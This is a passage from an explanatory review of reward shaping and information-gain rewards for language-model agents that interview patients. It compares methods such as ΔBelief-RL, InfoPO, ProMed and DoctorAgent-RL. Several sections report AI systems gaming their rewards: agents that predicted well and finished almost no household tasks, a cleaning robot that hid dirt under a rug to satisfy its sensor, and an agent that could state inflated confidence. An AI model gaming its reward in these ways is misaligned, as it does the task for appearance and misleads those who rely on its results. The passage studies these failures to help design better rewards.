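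F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times of the two visits. Each value still appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the terms cancel as before. Devlin and Kudenko even tested potentials that changed at random and never settled. Their proof assumes an episode that never ends, but Grześ shows that it carries over to episodes that do, provided that the final potential is 0.

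The cancellation can fail if the model is updated during an interview. Suppose an answer raises the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.1 to 0.2, and a training update then lowers the model's estimate for the same record to 0.15. The next answer raises it to 0.3. If the designer uses 0.15 as the new starting point, the agent receives log 2 twice, for a total of 1.39, when the change from 0.1 to 0.3 should earn only log 3, or 1.10. Keeping the model fixed during each interview and updating it afterwards avoids this.

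Researchers disagree about how far to rely on this result. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites it to justify improving the potential throughout training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) goes further, using the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, and proves that learning converges when the states are few enough to list in a table. But *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy, and recommends a model trained beforehand and then frozen.

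The cautious view seems safer for interviews, because Devlin and Kudenko's proof allows the potential to change over time but not to depend on what the agent chooses to write. If a designer asks the agent to state its confidence after each answer and rewards the increase, the agent could write 10% at the start and 90% at the end, whatever the patient said. Researchers can avoid this by reading the belief from the model's internal probabilities, but those also shift as training changes the model. Entropy can also reward a model for becoming confident in the wrong answer, as *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out. A frozen model can be wrong too, but the agent can't improve its score by changing that model's beliefs.

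### What GRPO does to the guarantee

The theorem concerns the sum of the rewards, but GRPO doesn't train on that sum directly. It divides by the group's standard deviation, which can give a tiny reward a large effect on training.

Suppose four interviews all end in the wrong diagnosis after the same number of questions, with total information gains of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 bits. Their outcome rewards are identical, so only the information reward differs. After dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. They are the same whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001, because λ multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation. In the earlier group with two right diagnoses out of eight, the standard deviation was 0.43, so at λ = 0.1 a difference of 0.2 bits would shift the advantage by only about 0.05, compared with 0.89 here. The information reward therefore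 has the most influence on the hardest cases, which the agent never gets right.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this effect can ruin an agent's performance. In one environment, language-model agents carried out simulated household tasks for a success reward of 10, plus a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. The prediction reward was the difference between successive prediction scores, multiplied by 0.1, so it could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1. Yet the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Reducing the weight to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, and success still ended at 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those without the prediction reward.

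These agents didn't interview anyone, and their reward favoured situations they could predict, whereas information gain favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict. Their particular failure may therefore not occur in medical interviews, but the same arithmetic applies. Murphy and Saenz have some protection because they also penalise questions. The division scales the penalty and the information reward equally, so the balance between them stays the same even when all eight interviews in a group fail. If λ is too high, however, the push towards extra questions will be strongest in the groups where every interview fails.

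Normalising each turn separately also breaks the guarantee, so restoring the negative rewards that clipping removed would not be enough. Auzina and colleagues compare each turn with the same turn in the other attempts, which gives feedback on individual questions. But each turn is divided by its own standard deviation, so a rise in the potential and an equal fall at another turn no longer cancel. Suppose a misleading answer raises the potential by 0.3 at turn 3 and a correction lowers it by 0.3 at turn 4. Leaving aside the group means, dividing by standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.6 turns these changes into +3 and −0.5.

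The comparison can also be unfair to an agent that starts well. Suppose two interviews each begin with 1 bit of entropy. The first gains 0.7 bits from its first question and 0.2 from its second, while the other gains 0.1 and then 0.6. At turn 2, the second interview looks better, although the first had only 0.3 bits left to gain and is still ahead overall, with 0.9 bits to 0.7. The theorem avoids this problem because a question's value depends on everything that follows from it, including the smaller rewards left for later questions.

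### A faulty outcome reward stays faulty

Even a perfect implementation preserves only the best policy for the outcome reward, and that reward may be wrong. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated cleaning robot that could either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The robot's reward came from a sensor that counted squares without visible dirt. To help it learn, Osei added potential-based shaping for moving towards the dirt and then the bin. The trained robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor's measure but delivered no dirt to the bin.

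The fault was in the sensor's reward. Osei also wrote two policies by hand, one that hid the dirt and one that delivered it, and over 20 layouts they scored 24.0 and 23.9 respectively. Potential-based shaping is designed to preserve the original preferences, so it gave the robot no reason to prefer delivering the dirt over hiding it. After Osei penalized hiding or abandoning dirt and added demonstrations of honest cleaning, the robot delivered two of the four loads.

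A medical agent would inherit the faults of its outcome reward in the same way. If that reward counts every correct diagnosis equally, and so favours Question 1 over Question 2, adding an information reward with the full guarantee would not change that preference, and the agent might learn it faster.

This also means that changing the goal is sometimes reasonable. If Murphy and Saenz's table and penalty per question are right, an agent that asks too few questions has failed to learn the best policy, and the designer should want a reward that helps it learn without changing the goal. But the table might leave something out, such as the value of a thorough history to the next doctor. Rewarding the agent for being certain when it finishes could then bring its goal closer to what patients need. In that case, λ sets how much certainty is worth compared with the patient's outcome, and the designer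 should justify it as carefully as the harms in the table.

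## How is information gain measured for a language model?

A language model has no explicit list of possible conditions, and it produces probabilities only for the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers therefore can't calculate the fall in entropy directly, the way Murphy and Saenz did in their simulator. Instead, some estimate entropy from the answers the model might give, others track the probability of the correct answer, and others check whether a reply changed what the agent did next. They call all of these information gain, but the same reply can earn a large reward under one measure and a negative reward under another.

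### Entropy over possible answers

Entropy is easiest to measure when someone can list the possible answers. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) describes an agent that must identify the object a user means in a picture and can ask questions when the user's description fits several objects. The method treats the N remaining objects as equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ N, and it rewards the agent for the total drop in entropy. Narrowing eight objects down to two lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 1. When rewarded only for the outcome, the agent often stopped while several objects still fit the description, or repeated its questions. A medical agent could use a list of diagnoses in the same way, but diagnoses are not equally likely, and someone would have to specify which diagnoses each reply rules out.

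If there is no list, a program can sample answers from the model. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* does this for an agent that searches documents. The model answers the same question several times with the new evidence and several times without it. A second model then groups the answers that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one answer. Adding up the probabilities within each group gives a belief, and the entropy of that belief is the semantic entropy:

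information gain = semantic entropy without the evidence − semantic entropy with it

Twelve samples were enough to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with an estimate from 64 samples.

Suppose the patient has had a heart attack, and the model's sampled answers are split evenly between heart attack and heartburn. The patient mentions that an antacid helped a little, and the model now gives heartburn a probability of 11/12. Entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.41, so the agent receives a reward of 0.59 bits for a reply that moved it towards the wrong diagnosis.

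Because of this problem, the researchers defined the entropy reward but trained on a different one:

reward = log p(correct group, with the evidence) − log p(correct group, without it)

In the example, the probability of the correct diagnosis falls from 1/2 to 1/12, so the reward is −2.58 bits. With this reward at a weight of 0.6, a small model's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 29.9% to 34.6%. Accuracy was 32.7% at a weight of 0.2, 31.5% at 0.4, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0. This pattern is uneven, so part of the improvement at 0.6 may be luck. The experiment is evidence for rewarding the probability of the correct answer, but it doesn't test entropy as a training reward.

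### A belief about properties

In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), the questioner has to identify an everyday object within 50 questions, without a list of candidates. Here information gain is a way of evaluating questions and not a training reward. After each reply, a separate language model lists the properties that the reply suggests and scores each one between −1 and 1. "It's shiny and metallic" might give metal 0.9 and steel 0.7. A program multiplies each property's current probability by e^score and rescales the results to add up to 1. The information gain is then

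gain = Σ new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief moved, whether or not it became more certain. In the earlier example of an agent that was 90% confident in disease B, learning of a fever raised the entropy by 0.42 bits. The divergence for the same answer is 0.24 bits. Averaged over both possible answers, the entropy reduction and the divergence are both 0.10 bits. So with exact probabilities, divergence rewards a surprising answer but, unlike clipping, does not raise the average reward for the question.

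The probabilities in GuessingGame are not exact, however, and the formula strongly favours new properties. A new property with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of e^0.9, or 2.46, while all the existing properties together have a weight of 1. The formula also sets the new property's previous probability to 10⁻¹². With two equally likely existing properties, the gain is about 19 nats. Giving the same score to one of the existing properties would gain only 0.09 nats. The measure therefore mostly detects replies that introduce something new. This is useful for identifying an object, but a patient can also introduce something new, such as a holiday, that may not help with a diagnosis.

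Hutson and colleagues ran the game on 858 objects. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a 43% shorter expected game, compared with 19% for a simpler measure that counted the candidates left in a database of common knowledge. Some of the 43% association may result from how the measure works. The belief starts empty and the first replies tend to introduce the most new properties, so a short game would have a high average gain even if its questions were no better.

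The researchers also used the measure to identify less effective ways of questioning. Gain dropped when the questioner repeatedly asked the same type of question, and it was higher for open questions than for yes-or-no questions. When the researchers banned consecutive questions of the same type, the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 39.4% to 80.0%. When they required open questions, except for final guesses, it rose to 97.4%. These were changes to the instructions, so the results don't show what an agent would learn if rewarded for the measured gain.

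### The probability of the correct answer

Training cases usually come with a correct answer, so a program can check how likely the model considers that answer after each reply. Auzina and colleagues use this in a method called ΔBelief-RL. After turn t, the program reads the probability b that the model gives to the correct answer and calculates

ΔBelief = log b(after turn t) − log b(after turn t − 1)

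The agent receives λ times this change if it is positive and nothing if it is negative. Clipping the negative changes in this way breaks the guarantee from potential-based shaping. The agent also receives an outcome reward for winning, and is penalized for each turn and for repeated or invalid questions.

Because the formula uses logarithms, every tenfold rise in probability gets the same reward, 2.30 nats. In the earlier A/B/C example, the patient needed emergency treatment once the probability of a heart attack exceeded 4.8%. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would get the same reward as a rise from 1% to 10%, but only the second would get the patient treated instead of left at home.

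Auzina and colleagues trained agents to play twenty questions, using versions of the language model Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A larger Qwen3 model answered the agents' questions. The agents first learned from example games, then practised on 1,000 secret words without seeing a list of possible words. The test used 433 other words, with a limit of 20 turns. The comparison agents received an outcome reward and a penalty for each turn, but no ΔBelief reward.

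| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Then outcome-only training | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Then ΔBelief-RL instead | 24.8% | 33.7% |

Without special training, DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model with about 670 billion parameters, won 14.4% of games. The agents trained with ΔBelief-RL reduced repeated questions faster than the comparison agents and finished games in fewer turns. When the limit rose to 50 turns, the 4-billion-parameter agent's lead over its outcome-only counterpart grew to 26 percentage points.

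These results are good evidence that the whole method works in this game, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward. ΔBelief-RL compares attempts turn by turn, while the outcome-only method gives each attempt a single score, so some of the benefit may come from that difference. It is also unclear how the smaller model improved. Its success rate was about 15 points higher than after training on example games alone, but its belief in the correct word grew during a game in much the same way at both stages.

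The agents also did better than the outcome-only agents on tasks they had not trained on. The table shows the differences in success rate, in percentage points.

| Task | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a city | +3.6 | +12.6 |
| Solve a murder mystery | +24.5 | +28.5 |
| Find a customer's fault | +5.1 | +11.1 |

They also scored up to 15% higher on a task where they had to learn a user's preferences before giving advice.

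The customer-service task is the closest of these to diagnosis. In one example, a car shook when its engine idled. The ΔBelief-RL agent asked about the engine, oil, fuel and transmission, and identified the worn engine mount with its tenth question. The outcome-only agent spent much of its interview guessing the make of the car and ran out of turns. But the simulated customer called the same car a Honda, a Toyota Corolla and a Toyota Camry, so the agents did not get reliable answers.

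Training worked best when the reward for belief changes had a weight of λ = 0.1, and it collapsed at 0.5 and above. A likely reason is that the belief changes were large compared with the reward for winning. They ranged from about −22 to 24 nats, while a win earned 2 points. At λ = 0.1, the largest change earned 2.4 points, slightly more than a win, and at 0.5 it earned 12.

Auzina and colleagues note that their method needs a correct answer for each training case and may reduce the variety of answers when several are acceptable. In medicine, an agent might earn no reward for useful questions about a patient's second illness because the answer key lists only the first.

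### Using the same signal for search

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai et al., 2025) uses almost the same formula to train agents that search the web. After each search, a program inserts the correct answer as if the agent were about to give it and calculates the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The reward is the rise in this average since the previous turn. Unlike ΔBelief-RL, the method keeps negative changes. It also subtracts the group's average gain from each turn's gain, so when searches usually help, a search that adds nothing gets a negative reward.

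A 7-billion-parameter model was tested on seven question-answering benchmarks and scored out of 100 on how well the words of its answers matched the correct ones. It scored 51.9 with only the outcome reward (standard GRPO), 53.5 with only the information reward, and 60.2 with both. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 32.3, 34.6 and 48.9, respectively. At both sizes, the information reward alone beat the outcome reward alone on all four benchmarks whose questions require several facts, but did worse on all three whose questions require one. This is what one would expect if the benefit comes from giving credit to intermediate steps.

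Wang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude from the information-only runs that their reward is "not subject to reward hacking". These benchmarks only require the correct short answer, so rewarding the agent for making that answer more likely is very close to rewarding the goal itself. In a clinic, the agent would also need to choose a safe treatment and avoid burdening the patient, and the probability of the correct diagnosis doesn't measure either.

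The method adds less than 0.02% to the time for a training step. The program adds copies of the correct answer to the end of the record and scores them all in one pass, basing each copy's score only on the turns up to a certain point. A later method, *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), uses the same kind of measurement to choose which unfinished attempts to continue.

### Whose belief, and compared with what?

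Both ΔBelief-RL and Wang and colleagues' method read the belief from the model they are training, so the measure changes as the agent learns. *TIPS* instead uses a separate teacher model's probability of the correct answer, in the potential-based form. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a frozen copy of the model and also change the comparison:

gain = log p(correct answer, with the user's reply) − log p(correct answer, with the reply removed)

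The comparison removes only the reply because the agent's own words can also change the model's belief. If the agent asks "Could this be a heart attack?", the model may assign a higher probability to a heart attack before the patient has answered. A comparison with the previous turn would count that increase as information. When both versions include the question, any difference in belief comes from the reply.

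Li, Wu and Meng tested their method on 1,952 questions about financial tables. Some were ambiguous, such as a question about a loss in an unspecified year. With the frozen model, the agent scored 0.795 out of 1 and asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions. With the model in training, it scored 0.607 and asked on only 23%. They ran each version once, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is large and in the direction expected from an unstable reward.

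With the information reward alone, the agent in this study asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions and 4% of the clear ones, so the reward did not by itself cause over-questioning. The researchers note that an information reward gives no feedback on attempts where the agent never asks anything. It can therefore improve the questions an agent asks but do little to stop it from committing to an answer too early. The full method added a bonus for asking about ambiguous questions and penalties for failing to ask about them or for asking about clear ones. These additions fixed much of the problem, but they need a label for whether each question is ambiguous, and the full agent also asked about 26% of the clear questions.

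### A change in the next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, avoid using the correct answer in the information reward. They measure whether the reply influenced what the agent did next. The agent asks a question, receives a reply and takes its next action, which may be another question. A program then calculates how likely the model was to produce that same action with the real reply, and how likely with the reply replaced by "No information found". The reward is

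reward = (1/L) × Σ [log p(token, with the reply) − log p(token, with the placeholder)]

where the sum covers the L tokens of the next action. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the reply and −1.7 with the placeholder, the question earns 1.2. If the agent would have done the same thing anyway, the question earns about 0. The extra calculations made training take about 1.63 times as long on average.

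InfoPO also includes an outcome reward, and it gives the information reward most weight when all attempts at a case have the same outcome. The outcome reward gives GRPO no training signal in such groups of attempts, which were common early in training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they made up 31% to 38% of groups on two of the three benchmarks and 76% on the third, which involved long customer-service tasks.

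Across the 13 scores from the three benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.455, compared with 0.410 for the best competing training method. A 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.481, compared with 0.416. These averages are rough because the scores use different scales and one task contributes about a third of the total. On a collaborative programming benchmark, the larger agent's code passed 53.4% of hidden tests, compared with 45.7% for the best competitor. On the customer-service tasks, the larger agent led by only about one percentage point, with success rates between 16% and 19%.

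Without the outcome reward, the averages fell to 0.312 and 0.319. The 4-billion-parameter model had averaged 0.326 before any training, so training it only to be influenced by replies made it slightly worse. Wang and colleagues' search agents, by contrast, did well with only an information reward. The tasks differ, but the results probably diverged because their reward contained the correct answer and InfoPO's does not.

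### What InfoPO's theorems prove

Kong and colleagues prove two theorems about the reward. The first is that its expected value equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, given the record so far. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, and it is zero when they are unrelated. Suppose a patient is equally likely to answer yes or no, and the agent orders a heart tracing after a yes and sends the patient home after a no. The reply determines which of two equally likely actions the agent takes, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

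The theorem describes an idealised version of the reward. It compares the action's probability after the real reply with its average probability over all possible replies. The program instead compares it with the action's probability after a placeholder reply, "No information found", which can give a different result. If the model would order a tracing 90% of the time after the placeholder, the reward is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, for a yes and log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, for a no. The average is 1.74 bits instead of 1. The program also divides by the length of the action, which the theorem doesn't.

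The second theorem concerns an agent that must identify which of M equally likely goals a user has. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected total reward must satisfy

total reward ≥ log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. With eight equally likely conditions and a target of 90% accuracy, this comes to 3 − 0.47 − 0.28, or about 2.25 bits. An agent whose replies influence its actions by less than this cannot reach 90%.

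The theorem shows that information is necessary for success, but not that it is sufficient. Suppose an agent learns which of the eight conditions a patient has and then always names the next one on the list. It is wrong every time, but it still earns the full 3 bits because its action depends completely on the reply.

A less extreme agent could ask for the name of the patient's dog and use it in the next question. The model would have been very unlikely to produce that name without the reply, so the question earns a reward. But Kong and colleagues found that useful actions on the customer-service tasks earned 0.380 on average, compared with 0.017 for meaningless ones. The reward therefore usually went to useful actions in those tasks, although the formula doesn't require it to.

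### What does each measure reward?

| What the program measures | What it needs | What it can wrongly reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy over answers | A list of answers, or samples and a way to group them | Confidence in a wrong answer |
| Movement of a belief about properties | A model to interpret replies | New but irrelevant details |
| Rise in the correct answer's probability | An answer key with one right answer | Distinctions that don't affect treatment |
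| Change in the next action | The agent's next action and a version of the record without the reply | Any influence on behaviour, good or bad |

An answer key prevents the agent from earning a reward for moving towards a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't make the reward depend on harm. In the A/B/C example, Question 1 separated two harmless conditions and Question 2 identified a heart attack. If the belief is accurate, the average rise in the log-probability of the true condition equals the expected information gain, so the average reward is still 1.00 bit for Question 1 and only 0.14 for Question 2. The agent would still learn to prefer the question that doesn't affect treatment.

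The choice of training cases could change which question earns more. When a patient is having a heart attack, Question 2 raises the probability of the correct diagnosis from 2% to 100% and earns 5.64 bits, while Question 1 earns 0.97 bits. If heart attacks made up more than about 17% of the training cases, and the model still started each case with a 2% probability of heart attack, Question 2 would earn more on average. So when designers who use an answer key choose how many cases of each condition to include, they are also deciding how much that condition matters.

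InfoPO's idealised reward depends on what counts as an action. If the agent only chooses between sending the patient home and emergency treatment, the reward is zero for Question 1 and 0.14 bits for Question 2, which ranks the two questions in the same order as their decision values. If the agent also names the most likely condition, the reward for Question 1 is 1.00 bit again. An agent that sent heart attack patients home and treated everyone else as an emergency would get the same 0.14 bits for Question 2 as one that did the opposite.

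## How do medical systems build clinical relevance into the reward?

Information gain does not account for harm, so designers of medical agents have tried other rewards. Some give credit for ruling out dangerous diseases, or use a second language model to check whether a question makes clinical sense. Others weight each fact in the case file by how much it contributes to the diagnosis. Several of these rewards require knowing the patient's diagnosis in advance. This is easy in training, but rewards based on a known diagnosis can give a useful question no credit because the patient answered "no".

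### Symptom checkers before language models

Early symptom checkers chose their questions from a fixed list of several hundred symptoms, and any one patient had only a few of them. An agent that asked at random got "no" almost every time, so it learned slowly. *REFUEL* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave its agent an extra reward for each symptom it asked about that the patient had.

One medical system used potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential was λ times the number of symptoms found, and it dropped to 0 when the agent committed to a diagnosis. Suppose λ is 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and the agent has found three symptoms. Finding a fourth gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 4 − 3 = 0.80, while a "no" answer gives 0.95 × 3 − 3 = −0.15.

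Peng and colleagues reward their agent for each symptom it finds, although a "no" can help a diagnosis as much as a "yes". They argue that the best policy still asks about a symptom the patient may not have, if this leads to the right diagnosis sooner. But an agent can take a long time to find that policy in training. They concede that their agent generally tended to look for any symptom rather than a key one, since every symptom earned the same reward. To counter this, they also trained the network to reconstruct the patient's full list of symptoms from the ones found so far, which is easier if the agent has asked about the key ones. With 73 possible diseases, the agent's top five guesses included the right one in 91.71% of cases.

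REFUEL's reward took no account of how dangerous a disease was. In 2022, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, worked with a physician to design one that did. Their agent produces a differential diagnosis, which is a list of plausible diseases with probabilities. Each question can earn three extra rewards:

- an exploration reward for how far the answer moves the belief in any direction, which counts for less as the interview goes on
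- a confirmation reward for how much closer the belief comes to the correct list, which counts for more as the interview goes on
- a severity reward for each severe disease that the agent correctly rules out.

A final reward then scores the finished list, including whether it contains the severe diseases that belong there.

The severity reward addresses the problem with Question 2 in the A/B/C example, which identified the heart attack but gained only 0.14 bits. The agent earns one unit when the probability of a severe disease falls below a threshold, however little the entropy changes. It loses that unit if it wrongly puts the disease back on the list, so it can't increase its reward by raising false alarms and then dismissing them.

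The researchers tested the agent on synthetic patients, with 49 possible diseases. They scored its disease lists with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed diseases that were correct) and recall (the share of correct diseases that the agent listed). A separate score measured how well the agent kept or excluded severe diseases.

| Extra rewards | Turns | F1 of the list | Severe diseases |
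|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.56 | 93.11 | 73.55 |
| All | 19.71 | 94.24 | 73.88 |
| All except exploration | 18.01 | 94.49 | 73.92 |

With all the rewards, the agent took about two more turns and its lists were about one point better. Removing the exploration reward, which is given for changing the belief, eliminated most of the extra turns without making the lists worse. So the exploration reward seems to have caused mild over-questioning, while the other rewards helped slightly more.

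Changing what the agent had to predict had a much larger effect. It scored 10.62 on severe diseases when trained to name the one true disease, compared with 73.88 when trained on the whole list. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the score also uses the list. But an agent that has to name one disease has no reason to mention a heart attack with a probability of 2%, while an agent that predicts a list can include it.

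### Rewarding a complete history

Language models made it possible to interview a patient in free text, without a fixed list of questions. In *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*, Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models to take a patient's history for a doctor to use. The researchers scored the written history rather than a diagnosis.

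Each training case contains about 10 to 15 "clinical entities", such as symptoms, their timing and past illnesses. A program keeps track of the ones the patient hasn't yet revealed. For each of these it estimates p, the probability that a proposed question will reveal it, by comparing the wording and meaning of the two and asking the language model GPT-4o-mini how relevant the question is. The printed formula for the information gain is equivalent to

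gain = Σ [1 − H(p)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

with the sum taken over the entities still missing. The idea is that each missing entity starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and a good question reduces it. But H(p) measures how hard it is to predict whether the question will reveal the entity. It doesn't measure how much the agent would learn about the patient.

| Chance that the question reveals the entity | Gain |
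|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |

A question that almost certainly won't reveal an entity therefore earns as much as one that almost certainly will. Because the program keeps p between 5% and 95%, a question about the patient's zodiac sign earns 0.71 bits for each missing entity, or 8.6 bits if twelve are missing. A question that is almost sure to reveal one of the twelve and has no bearing on the others earns the same. An open question with a 50% chance of revealing each of the twelve earns nothing, although it would reveal six on average.

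Adding up the probabilities would work better. The zodiac question would then score 0.6, the targeted question 1.5 and the open question 6. Verma and colleagues weight some categories of entity more heavily than others, but this doesn't help, because an important entity then earns a larger reward for being unlikely to come up.

The reward also includes a quality score, which may correct some of these rankings. GPT-4o-mini rates each question from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including clinical relevance and specificity, and the resulting score is added to the reward with a weight of 0.3. When two questions have the same information gain, like the zodiac question and the targeted one, the quality score determines which ranks higher. But even if the five ratings are summed, they add at most 1.5 to the reward, which is too little to close the open question's gap of 8.6.

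The models did better after training, despite the formula. The researchers trained them on 350 short cases and tested them on 48 similar cases and 50 longer hospital records. The table gives the F1 of the written histories before and after training, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Similar cases | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.367 → 0.384 | 0.308 → 0.336 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.368 → 0.408 | 0.256 → 0.289 |

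The quality score may have produced these improvements, or the code may differ from the printed formula. Verma and colleagues don't report any run that used only one part of the reward, so their results are weak evidence that the information part helped.

The test score also has a problem with clinical relevance, because it can penalize useful findings. In one example, the reference history mentions chest pain, dizziness and reduced consciousness. The agent's history includes the first two, misses the third, and adds that the patient denies having a fever or a cough. The scoring counts both denials as errors, for a precision of 2/4, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.57. Without the denials, the F1 would be 0.80. Yet a doctor would usually want to know about them, because they make a chest infection less likely as the cause of the chest pain.

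In another case, a 55-year-old woman had tingling and weakness that began after she adopted a vegan diet. The agent's history contained all six statements in the reference, but its F1 was 0.375 because the scoring marked 20 other statements as unsupported. One was that her bowel habits hadn't changed, even though the case file lists "No change in bowel habits". Another was that the tingling was mostly in her hands and feet. Because extra statements like these lower F1, an agent could score higher by gathering less information.

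### A point for every answer

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler rule. Their agent, DoctorAgent-RL, earns 1 point for each question that the simulated patient answers normally and loses 2 if the patient refuses. It also loses points for badly formed questions and for failing to give a diagnosis. At the end it earns

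5 × (F1 of the diagnosis + F1 of the recommended care)

which is at most 10 points. Eight answered questions are therefore worth almost as much as a perfect diagnosis with perfect advice. One more answer earns as much as raising the F1 of the diagnosis by 0.2. A refusal gives the agent some guidance about which questions suit the case, but the reward doesn't distinguish an answer that settles the diagnosis from one that has nothing to do with it.

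The experiments give little sign that this caused over-questioning, though it looks as if it would. During training, each case had a random limit of 2 to 10 turns. The researchers then tested several versions of the agent, and another language model scored the diagnosis and advice out of 100.

| Version | Score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.6 | 6.3 |
| Imitation of example dialogues only | 47.4 | 9.0 |
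| Reinforcement learning only | 48.4 | 5.8 |
| Both (DoctorAgent-RL) | 53.9 | 8.6 |

Reinforcement learning slightly shortened the interviews, whether it started from the untrained model or from the model trained by imitation. The long interviews came from imitating the example dialogues. The limit on turns and the penalty for refusals may have kept the agent from asking extra questions, or the agent may have found it easier to earn points through the diagnosis. Feng and colleagues did not train a version without the point for each answer, so nobody knows whether that reward helped.

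Other developers have a language model judge the consultation. For example, *ResidencyRL* (2026) lists Baichuan-M2 as a medical model trained with a simulated patient and a second model that writes scoring rubrics. A rubric can include any clinical consideration, but the quality of the reward depends on the quality of the rubric.

### Which facts matter for the diagnosis?

*ProMed* aims to reward a question according to how much its answer helps with the diagnosis. It starts with medical exam questions and uses a language model to split each case into "atomic facts", such as "The patient is 70 years old" or "The patient reports blood in his urine". The agent sees only some of these facts at the start. After each reply, it writes a summary of what it understands about the patient, and another model checks which facts the summary now contains.

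*ProMed* weighs each new fact by how much it raises the agent's log-probability of the correct answer, because a simple count would give the patient's age the same weight as a decisive test result. Weighing facts individually is difficult because a fact's value often depends on the others. Abdominal tenderness and a raised white-cell count may each be weak evidence of appendicitis, but together they strongly suggest it.

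Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a team, deal with such combinations. The method adds the facts one at a time, notes how much each one contributes, and averages this over every possible order. Suppose the model gives appendicitis a probability of 1/16 with neither fact, 1/8 with only the tenderness, 1/16 with only the white-cell count, and 1/2 with both. Counting each doubling of the probability as 1, the contributions are:

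| Order | Tenderness adds | White-cell count adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tenderness first | 1 | 2 |
| White-cell count first | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |

The white-cell count looks worthless on its own, but the Shapley value gives it a third of the credit because it helps once the agent knows about the tenderness. Assigning credit this way partly solves the problem of valuing questions one at a time, which also affected decision value.

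Ten facts can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the program samples a few orders. Five to fifteen were typically enough for the estimates to settle. The program also recalculates the values during training, as the model changes.

The researchers checked the method by adding irrelevant facts, such as the patient's zodiac sign or hair colour, to 100 cases. The fact with the highest Shapley value was medically relevant 96% of the time. When they scored each fact in isolation instead, the top fact was relevant 80% of the time.

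But a Shapley value averages a fact's contribution over all orders, and the agent asks its questions in only one. Suppose two facts are interchangeable, so that learning either one raises the probability from 1/16 to 1/2 and learning the other then adds nothing. Each has a Shapley value of 1.5, so an agent that already knows one fact still earns 1.5 for learning the other, even though it no longer helps.

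### From Shapley values to a reward

Shapley values can be negative, because a fact can make the correct answer seem less likely. *ProMed* converts them into positive weights with a function called softmax:

weight of a fact = e^(its value) / Σ e^(value of each fact)

For a case with four facts, this could give:

| Fact | Shapley value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Helpful | 0.3 | 0.18 |
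| Irrelevant | 0 | 0.13 |
| Misleading | −0.2 | 0.11 |

So the agent earns a reward for every fact it uncovers, including one that points to the wrong diagnosis. A question that brings out both the irrelevant fact and the misleading one earns 0.24, more than a question that brings out the helpful one. The problem gets worse in longer cases. If one decisive fact has a value of 1.5 and nine irrelevant facts have a value of 0, the decisive fact gets a weight of 0.33 and the irrelevant ones share the remaining 0.67. The zodiac test doesn't detect this because it checks only how the facts rank, and even the lowest-ranked fact earns a reward.

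It can make sense to reward a misleading fact. If an antacid eased the pain of a patient with a heart attack, a doctor would want to know, even though the relief points towards heartburn. But then the reward is for thoroughness, and this argument doesn't justify rewarding irrelevant facts. A designer who wanted to reward only helpful facts could set negative values to zero and divide each value by the total, which would give weights of 0.83, 0.17, 0 and 0.

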